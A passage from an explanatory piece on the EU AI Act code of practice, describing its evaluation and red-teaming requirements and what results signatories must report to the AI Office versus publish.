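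The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists kinds of evaluation, such as question sets and red-teaming, but doesn't name any test. It gives more detail on method. One requirement, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), is that companies give a model the tools, computing time and training that a realistic attacker could use.

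The code requires signatories to give regulators much more than California's law does. They must send the EU's AI Office "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", explain how they ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of the model's answers. They may not redact this report unless national security law requires it. If a signatory ran VCT and left the score out of its public card, the AI Office should still have it.

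The public is entitled to much less. Signatories only have to publish a summary with high-level results, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.
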